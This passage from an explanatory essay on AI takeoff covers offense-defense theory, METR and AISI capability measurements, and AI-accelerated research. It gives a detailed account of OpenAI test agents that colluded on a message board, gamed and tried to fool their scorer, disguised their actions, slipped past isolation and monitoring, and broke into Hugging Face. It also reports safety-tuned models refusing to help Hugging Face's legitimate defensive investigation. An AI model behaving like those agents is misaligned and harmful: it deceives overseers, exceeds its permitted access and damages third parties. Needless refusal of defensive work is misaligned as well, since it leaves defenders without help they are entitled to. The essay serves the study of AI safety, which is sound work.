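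O'Keefe's strongest objection is that an AI would need an advantage only once. Stronger powers have conquered or wiped out many societies, and it did not help those societies that the conquerors later had to defend themselves. A balance that is stable over six centuries could still include periods when one side was helpless.

O'Keefe also noted that the deadliest wars have killed a growing share of the world's population. One reader thought this was because wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the local population, by the reader's figure, but barely affected the global death rate.

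The writer Gwern Branwen objected that the graph can't include weapons that nobody chose to build. He argued that a fairly small number of nuclear bombs designed to spread radioactive material could make much of the Earth uninhabitable. Sane governments have no use for such bombs, and probably fewer than ten governments have ever been able to consider building them, which is far too few to show that nobody ever would.

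### Why more spending can help attackers and then defenders

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens if both sides invest more in a conflict. They object to describing the balance as a single ratio, such as three dollars of attack for each dollar of defence, because the ratio may depend on how much the defender spends.

They give the example of a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border is almost useless, because the attacker can go around it. Doubling the spending closes the gap, so the wall becomes much more than twice as effective. France did not extend the Maginot Line, a string of fortifications, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. That let Germany get past it in 1940.

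Software flaws can work in a similar way. An attacker wants a flaw that the defenders haven't found, since they can fix the ones they know about. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one on average. If the attacker spends A units and the defenders spend D, with neither above N, and the two sides search independently, the attacker can expect to find this many flaws that the defenders have missed:

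A × (N − D) / N

The table shows the result for a program with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Effort by each side | Share of flaws the defenders miss | Usable flaws for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

At first, extra effort helps the attacker, because there are still many flaws the defenders haven't found. Eventually the defenders find nearly all of them, and the attacker's extra effort mostly turns up flaws they have already fixed.

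This means k, the cost of defence relative to attack, isn't constant. Suppose the defenders want to limit the attacker to half a usable flaw on average. If the attacker spends one unit, the defenders must spend five, so k is 5. Against five units they must spend nine, so k is 1.8, and against ten they must spend 9.5, so k is 0.95. An estimate of k from today's small conflicts could therefore be far too high for a conflict between large numbers of AI systems.

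The example assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that defenders fix each flaw as soon as they find it. If developers add flaws faster than anyone can find them, the defenders may never reach the bottom of the table. One reader of Tabarrok's essay suggested that a fixed delay, such as the time people take to respond, could matter much more once attacks become very fast. But Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defenders.

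Other kinds of attack may never reach the stage where more spending helps defenders. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 90% of the interceptors hit, one missile gets through when each side fires ten, and ten get through when each side fires a hundred. The ship can't solve this by firing a huge number of interceptors at once, because they would get in each other's way.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left biological attacks for later work. Defenders can close every gap when the list of flaws is fixed, but that would be hard with germs, because nobody can make a vaccine in advance for every germ that someone might design. Measures that work against many germs at once, such as the cleaner air that Buterin proposes, would come closer to closing every gap.

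### When the technology is the opponent

An article in War on the Rocks points out that past attempts to predict how the balance between attack and defense would change have often failed. Before the First World War, European powers didn't foresee how much machine guns and barbed wire would help defenders. AI's effect is even harder to predict from past weapons, because AI might choose its own targets and improve its own methods.

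In the wars on Tabarrok's graph, people decided how to use the weapons and had to live in the world the wars left behind. O'Keefe imagines an AI that makes the air unbreathable. People would need sealed buildings to survive, but the AI might need hardly any protection if it no longer relied on human labour. It might also use weapons that people couldn't understand or operate, so they couldn't copy its attacks as rival countries usually copy each other's.

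One reader of O'Keefe's post argued that we can't learn much from wars between people, because the winner almost always wants a habitable environment afterwards. The reader suggested looking instead at how people have treated rainforests, buffalo and rats. O'Keefe agreed that conflict between species might be the better comparison in extreme cases. But he thought people would still need to ask ordinary questions about attack and defence, such as whether they could keep an AI from seizing control of nuclear weapons.

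The comparison with animals also has a weakness. People, unlike buffalo facing human hunters, could study a hostile AI and build machines to fight it, and they might have aligned AI to help.

The usefulness of the history of war may therefore depend on how much the AI still needs people. A rogue AI on rented computers would need electricity, replacement chips and people to maintain the equipment. A plague that killed those people could destroy the AI too, so the AI, much like a human attacker, would have a reason to hold back. It would lose that reason once robots could run the power stations and chip factories.

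## Measurements of AI progress and of AI-run research

Measurements of current AI are more direct evidence about takeoff than the history of ships and explosives, but they can test only some of the camps' predictions. Christiano's view implies that AI will improve fairly steadily, and that AIs that are mediocre at research will speed up progress before excellent ones exist. *AI 2027* expects something similar at first, followed by ever faster progress as AI takes over the research. Yudkowsky's view is harder to test, because if AI resembles Fermi's reactor, as he argues, steady progress today doesn't count against him.

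### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI. Most of the tasks involve software or AI research, and a computer can score all of them. METR works out how long a skilled person needs for each task, where possible by timing people with relevant expertise. Then, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it runs each AI model about eight times on every task. Finally, it fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write the curve is

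P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is one hour and s is 1. The AI then succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person an hour, 80% of those that take 15 minutes and 20% of those that take four hours. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

A one-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI works for an hour, since it may finish in minutes. It also doesn't mean the AI could take over an hour of someone's working day, because most jobs don't consist of self-contained tasks with answers a computer can check.

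In 2025, the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR switched to an expanded set of 228 tasks and found faster growth: the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. METR warned that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

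### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR can measure an AI's horizon only if it has tasks that the AI usually fails, and it has been running out of such tasks. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from five hours to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. For this reason, METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

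The human times are uncertain too. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In March 2026, METR suggested that correcting for errors in task lengths might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it thought the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

The effect of these errors on forecasts depends on their size. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, nearly four doublings above Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours. If horizons doubled every four months, AI would reach a one-month horizon about 15 months after Opus 4.6, in the spring of 2027. A 30% error in the starting point would move that date by two months. Starting from five hours instead of 66 would move it by 15 months.

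The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

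By Lee's figures, the best models passed through most of that easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of four minutes, and December 2024, when o1 had one of 40 minutes. Fithian's result may mean that METR's chart exaggerates progress in those years, but it doesn't explain the rapid growth since.

Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In a January 2026 list of the measure's limitations, METR reported similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because AI was poor at reading the screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. AI could therefore become very good at research long before it could run the power stations and chip factories that a rogue AI would need.

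### Whether the results carry over to real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's chart is almost no help in judging whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers or threaten people's survival. The chart's tasks are scored automatically and don't involve other AI agents. They rarely require the AI to use a limited resource efficiently, and mistakes seldom set it back much. Witkin also thinks METR timed too few people and relied too heavily on its own peers.

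METR had acknowledged the differences between its tasks and real ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented new METR results that included much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

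One likely reason is that developers train AI by trial and error, which works best when a computer can check the answer at once. But it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

OpenAI has published figures on its own researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often AI agents completed research tasks on their own in 2026:

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
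|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart and *AI 2027* greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. In October, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the tasks that take people two to four hours, eight months after the release of a model that METR estimated had a 12-hour time horizon. Naam adds that the gap is widening. From June to October, the length of real OpenAI tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

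He is right about the gap, but OpenAI's figures also show rapid growth. Agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete about 23% of the time more than doubled in those seven months, faster than METR's original trend.

If AI's time horizon on real work were always a quarter of its horizon on METR's tasks, and both doubled every four months, its horizon on real work would be only eight months behind. Naam's claim that the gap is widening therefore matters more than the gap's size, but his evidence from OpenAI covers only four months.

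METR has also measured whether AI saves time for open-source software developers. In early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later experiment, developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, although both results were compatible with no effect. METR concluded in February 2026 that AI had probably started to save developers time. It couldn't tell how much, because the developers and tasks that AI would help most may have been missing from the experiment.

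### How much of AI research AI does

Anthropic says that Claude writes about 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Those models may misjudge their own contribution, and neither percentage measures how much Claude speeds up the research.

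Anthropic found that Claude came to produce code faster than people could review it. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts this kind of friction.

OpenAI's researchers find AI useful. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. In a survey, researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These trades were hypothetical, so the answers are only rough evidence of what the agents are worth.

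METR has also tested whether AI can produce research improvements more cheaply than people. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR looks for the budget, which it calls the expenditure horizon, at which people and AI would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, AI achieves more improvement for the same money.

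METR used interviews and an AI model's estimates to calculate that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in training speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models produced no gain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

This was a demanding test because volunteers had already made the training 33 times as fast and had probably found the easy gains. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the AI's ideas usable in principle, but found many of them unoriginal. METR called its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

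### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from an 11-week METR investigation that ran from August to October 2026. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of the results.

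METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the evidence for the estimate came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

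Epoch AI's own index, which follows models from many companies, has risen more steadily. Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to say whether progress had sped up. The main sign of a speedup was a single model, Claude Mythos, whose abilities might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute.

Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit the explanation that progress jumped once, at Mythos, with no other change of pace. The public models alone could fit it, the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR was also confident that faster growth in training computing power hadn't caused the acceleration.

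METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace, so AI would be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

The difference between 1.7 and two matters because of a threshold Anthropic set itself. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development.

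Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the company's pace due to AI, and thezvi reports that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the November assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's central figures put the total pace at the threshold and AI's contribution just below it, so whether Anthropic has crossed it may depend on which of the two figures is used.

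Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. In informal polls, those using the strongest internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. Even if the answers are accurate, they don't meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining progress. That threshold was nearly twelvefold, but it was for Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

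METR gave several reasons why its own estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. On the other hand, automating more of the research could speed it up further. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

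Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

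METR doesn't take payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to, and free use of, their models. It has also criticised Anthropic, judging in May 2026 that the company had not adequately supported its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

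### Which predictions the results support

Some results fit both a gradual takeoff and the early part of a fast one. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, and AI is helping researchers well before it can replace them, as both Christiano and *AI 2027* expected.

AI's poor judgement and the shortage of human reviewers fit a gradual takeoff better than a fast one. If AI can't choose good research directions or design useful tests, people still have to do that work, which limits how fast the rest of the research can go. OpenAI's low success rates on some routine engineering work also fit a gradual takeoff better.

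The acceleration at Anthropic fits the early part of a fast takeoff better, and it surprised several people who study the subject. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The doubling came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, by thezvi's estimate. Naam thinks the same scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can do alone. Both could be right, because AI can make a team much faster even if it can't finish long projects alone.

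But a doubled pace is much less than a fast takeoff requires, and well below the eightfold initial speed-up that Davidson and Houlden expect from full automation. The doubling could also be a one-time gain, like that of a company that adopts a very useful tool, speeds up, and then levels off. If the gain were self-sustaining, the pace would keep rising as each new model was used in the research, but Anthropic's faster period had lasted only about a year, which is too short to show this.

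Christiano no longer thinks a gradual takeoff is a reason to expect much time. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he sees a "meaningful risk" of permanently and catastrophically losing control of AI in the very near term. He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to help reduce the danger.

None of these measurements tests Byrnes's prediction of a fast takeoff from a more brain-like kind of AI, because METR's tasks, Anthropic's index and OpenAI's records all track systems built on language models. A new kind of AI would not appear in them until it worked well enough to compete with those systems, so a fast takeoff could still begin in 2037 even if METR's time horizons stopped growing in 2027.

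The measurements are somewhat relevant to Byrnes's other claim, that language models will never become superintelligent. The models' weak judgement fits this claim so far, but better training might correct that weakness. If a language model chose its own research questions and regularly produced results that experts found valuable, his claim would look much less likely.

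## AI attack and defence in computer networks

Computer networks are the first place where people can test claims about AI attack and defence on real systems. AI models already find software flaws, break into computers and help people stop break-ins. Barak and Greenblatt could only guess how many experts it would take to stop 50 malicious biologists. Nobody has a precise ratio of defenders to attackers for networks either, but the evidence includes test results and, since July 2026, a large attack that AI agents carried out on their own initiative.

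### Attacks on a network that nobody defends

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

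A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had taken over the network in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. With so few attempts, the newer version's improvement on the earlier version's three could be luck. There is clearer evidence of progress in AISI's other simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, which the newer version completed in three of ten attempts and no model had completed before.

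AISI also measures time horizons for hacking tasks, using an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling every year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means a nearly sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, though *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they belong to a new, faster trend. Like METR, AISI is running out of tasks that the best models fail. It has only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

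Attackers can also improve their results by using more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on AISI's two simulations. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing power by the same factor, performance rose by about the same amount, and they saw no sign of it levelling off. This gives some support to Barak's practice of measuring each side's strength in computing power. But it conflicts with his assumption that strength is proportional to computing power, because each equal gain takes more computing power than the last.

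The simulations leave out most of what makes a real attack difficult. They have no defenders watching the network and few of the usual security tools, and the AI isn't penalised for setting off alarms. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance of the attacker being noticed and shut out, an attack that always worked on the undefended network would work about 19% of the time. At 10% per step, it would work about 3% of the time. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system, and it is building simulations with active defences.

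The calculation assumes that somebody acts on the alarm, which turned out to be the hard part in July.

### Finding flaws and getting them fixed

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The finalists' automated systems searched open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for such flaws.

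AI can write a patch in minutes, but a patch protects people only after they install it, and AI can't make an organisation such as a hospital restart its machines to do so. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread around the world through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, because many people hadn't updated their computers.

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing alongside Mythos Preview. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes the project as a cybersecurity testing alliance with other companies, including rival AI developers. OpenAI has a programme for defenders called Daybreak. Such programmes work if defenders fix the flaws they find before attackers get AI that is equally good at finding them, so the number of flaws found is a poor measure of success.

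The head start may be short. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's supervision. AISI found that one recent open-weight model was four to seven months behind the best models on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Four months would be enough to cover a two-month delay like the one before WannaCry, but equipment that its owners rarely or never update would still be vulnerable when the head start ended.

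If developers fix flaws before they release a program, as Buterin hopes, new software will avoid this problem. For software already in use, the time between finding a flaw and installing the fix probably matters more than how good either side's AI is at finding flaws.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent here is a running copy of a model that can use a computer and work alone for hours or days. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability at the time, and had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

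OpenAI says the trouble began in May, when an agent in training couldn't reach a file it needed and left a note on a shared internal service asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, creating a message board. In late June, agents took control of the service, and on 4 July they overloaded it until it stopped working.

OpenAI took the service offline and repaired it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had solved the problem. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built another message board in a different way.

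Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating why the agents behaved like this. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw, and the test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents with impossible tasks usually began looking for ways to cheat, which led them to the message board.

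Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers, so hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool it. They targeted Hugging Face mainly because they thought it might hold information about how the scorer worked.

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face passwords and keys that people had left exposed on the public internet, and shared them. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private information. Hundreds of other agents stopped what they were doing to join in, and about 700 eventually took part. About 1,200 agents used the message board that week and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

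The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its network and downloaded four private collections of code. The damage to customers was small. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes a Hugging Face statement listing five customer datasets that the agents accessed, all apparently containing hacking challenges and their solutions. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models or software it distributes.

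### Who noticed and how long it took

Both companies had alarms that went off. OpenAI had at least two good chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

| Date | Alert | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring picks up suspicious activity in its research network | Staff trace it to the hacking test and the message board, and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI gets an alert after the overloaded service fails | It takes the service offline, makes repairs and resumes testing two days later |
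| During the attack | Several of Hugging Face's security tools raise alerts | Hugging Face locks the last agents out on 13 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring picks up unusual activity in its own systems | It stops the test and links it to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for such incidents didn't understand how much the agents were communicating.

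Hugging Face did better, although it did not know who was attacking it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection of the break-in to a language model that sorts the company's security alerts and connected the ones that mattered. The model connected them late, however. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze, summarises a longer report from Hugging Face. It says several security tools had raised alerts, but nobody combined them into a full picture while the attack was under way. Much of the attack happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a member of staff within minutes on any day.

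The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's network, according to the company's report, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. The defenders also had some luck. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* notes that most of the agents, including the coordinators, stopped all at once early on 12 July, for reasons nobody knows. Hugging Face had to remove only the rest.

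OpenAI took longer. After the attack ended, agents in a separate test found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to gain administrator access to OpenAI's own computers. This set off the alert on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped running the main model responsible on 25 July, and found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

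AI was most useful to Hugging Face after the attack. The company's AI agents used a log of more than 17,000 actions to work out in hours what had happened, which would normally have taken days. An ordinary search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys, because the attackers had disguised the rest.

But the first AI models Hugging Face tried, which came from American companies, refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) says this choice attracted even more attention than the attack. Barten and Martin had worried that a defensive AI would have to obey rules that an attacker could ignore. In this case, the models that refused were following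 their developers' rules, while the attacking agents had most of theirs switched off for the test.

The refusals quickly affected the industry. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open tools for defence. With open tools, the next victim would not have to search for a model willing to help, but attackers can use them too.

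The attack also led to repairs. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) links to release notes in which the maker of the shared service credits OpenAI with reporting eight flaws. OpenAI reported the first on 6 July, and the notes were public by 28 July. That is fairly quick, but the agents had needed only about two days to get around OpenAI's repairs. On 19 July, agents also used a recent, publicly known flaw that OpenAI had not yet fixed on its machine.

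### Cooperation among copies

The incident is the best evidence so far on whether AI systems would collude. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one experimental model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but most never found the message board. Of the 533 active on it at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

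Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help everyone cheat and because they tended to help their peers. One agent declined after judging the attack malicious. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked for that agent's name so that people could honour it.

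The agents cooperated in fairly sophisticated ways. One became the main organiser and sent hundreds of assignments, and some of the others delegated parts of their work in turn. Agents also agreed on signals for claiming a job or telling others to stop, although they sometimes came into conflict. Some agents recruited others that had little of their budget left, pressing them to try risky experiments that might ruin their own task but from which the group would learn something. Several volunteered, which ended their runs early.

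These agents sometimes helped when they had nothing to gain, unlike an AI that weighs its own gains before joining a plot. They also cooperated without the insight into each other's thinking that Yudkowsky expects of very intelligent AIs, apparently because they were inclined to help.

Most of the conditions matched those that Drexler says make collusion easier. The agents had similar histories and aims, could all read the same messages, and dealt with each other repeatedly. OpenAI had been trying to follow his advice to keep AI systems apart, which looks sensible, but the agents got around the separation by using a service they needed for their work. Having many agents didn't make this plot harder, because an agent couldn't spoil it just by refusing to join.

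OpenAI had trained the experimental model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which may have made the agents unusually cooperative. Some of that training took place while the earlier message board existed. The agents may also have mistaken each other's requests for legitimate instructions. A model with different training might behave differently, and nobody has seen whether agents from rival companies would help each other like this. But companies will keep training agents to be persistent and to work in teams, since both make them more useful.

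The investigators' account also has limits. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and could remove non-public information from the report. A reader on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

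Wijk and colleagues also had too much material to read, so they used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. It made errors that they missed for some time, and its analysis often favoured the agents whose records it was reading. Anyone who plans to supervise AI with AI will have this problem, and longer records will make it worse.

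In at least 7% of the records, an agent had disguised what it was doing. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. The investigators couldn't rule out more extensive tampering that they had missed.

### What optimists can take from it

An optimist could say that Hugging Face, a much smaller company than OpenAI, threw out the attackers within three days and lost very little. The attackers' methods weren't superhuman. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, by a group that tracks attacks on the internet, says that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and that familiar precautions still work. noze similarly blames three ordinary mistakes in how Hugging Face set up its accounts and keys. OpenAI adds that the monitoring it uses for its public products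 would have recognised the attack as unsafe. On this view, the incident is the kind of failure Barnett and colleagues expect, one that people can see and correct before AI is powerful enough to do worse.

That is mostly right about this attack, but it leaves out where the attackers got their computing power. Barak's argument depends on law-abiding organisations controlling far more computing power than hostile AI does. OpenAI is one of those organisations, and its computers ran the attack for days before anyone there noticed. If a defender's own AI can turn against it like this, the number of chips that responsible companies own is a poor guide to who would win.

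The speed of AI attacks also makes defence harder. noze quotes a conclusion from Hugging Face's report: "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." Most companies have old mistakes in their systems that no human attacker has had the patience to find. Defensive AI could find them too, so this disadvantage may be temporary, but only for companies that look for and correct their mistakes.

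### What gradualists and fast-takeoff researchers can take from it

Those who fear a gradual loss of control have the most to say about the incident, partly because two of them investigated it. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that she had expected a few agents to have broken out separately in search of an answer key. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, the attack felt to her "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The figure is her comparison of how many agents cooperated, how ambitious they were and how much they deceived, not a probability. In a post that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, OpenAI researcher Micah Carroll similarly wrote that if this didn't convince people that misalignment would be a key concern, he didn't know what would.

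The Hugging Face incident fits this camp's expectations well. Systems far from superintelligent did something harmful, people had warnings, and the company carried on because each warning looked manageable. Christiano feared that governments might never get a medium-sized failure as a warning, and this incident may be one.

A researcher who expects a fast takeoff would probably be less impressed by how the attack ended. In early July, OpenAI believed it had solved the problem, which resembles the misplaced self-congratulation Yudkowsky had predicted. From his point of view, the agents at Hugging Face weren't trying to beat the defenders. They left thousands of messages that investigators could find, and he wouldn't expect a superintelligence to be so careless.

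The incident weakens one reply to him, that AI systems would be too selfish or too suspicious of each other to cooperate. It can't show whether he is right about superintelligence. It also doesn't show that one system can become far more capable than all others, since the main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From one company to the world

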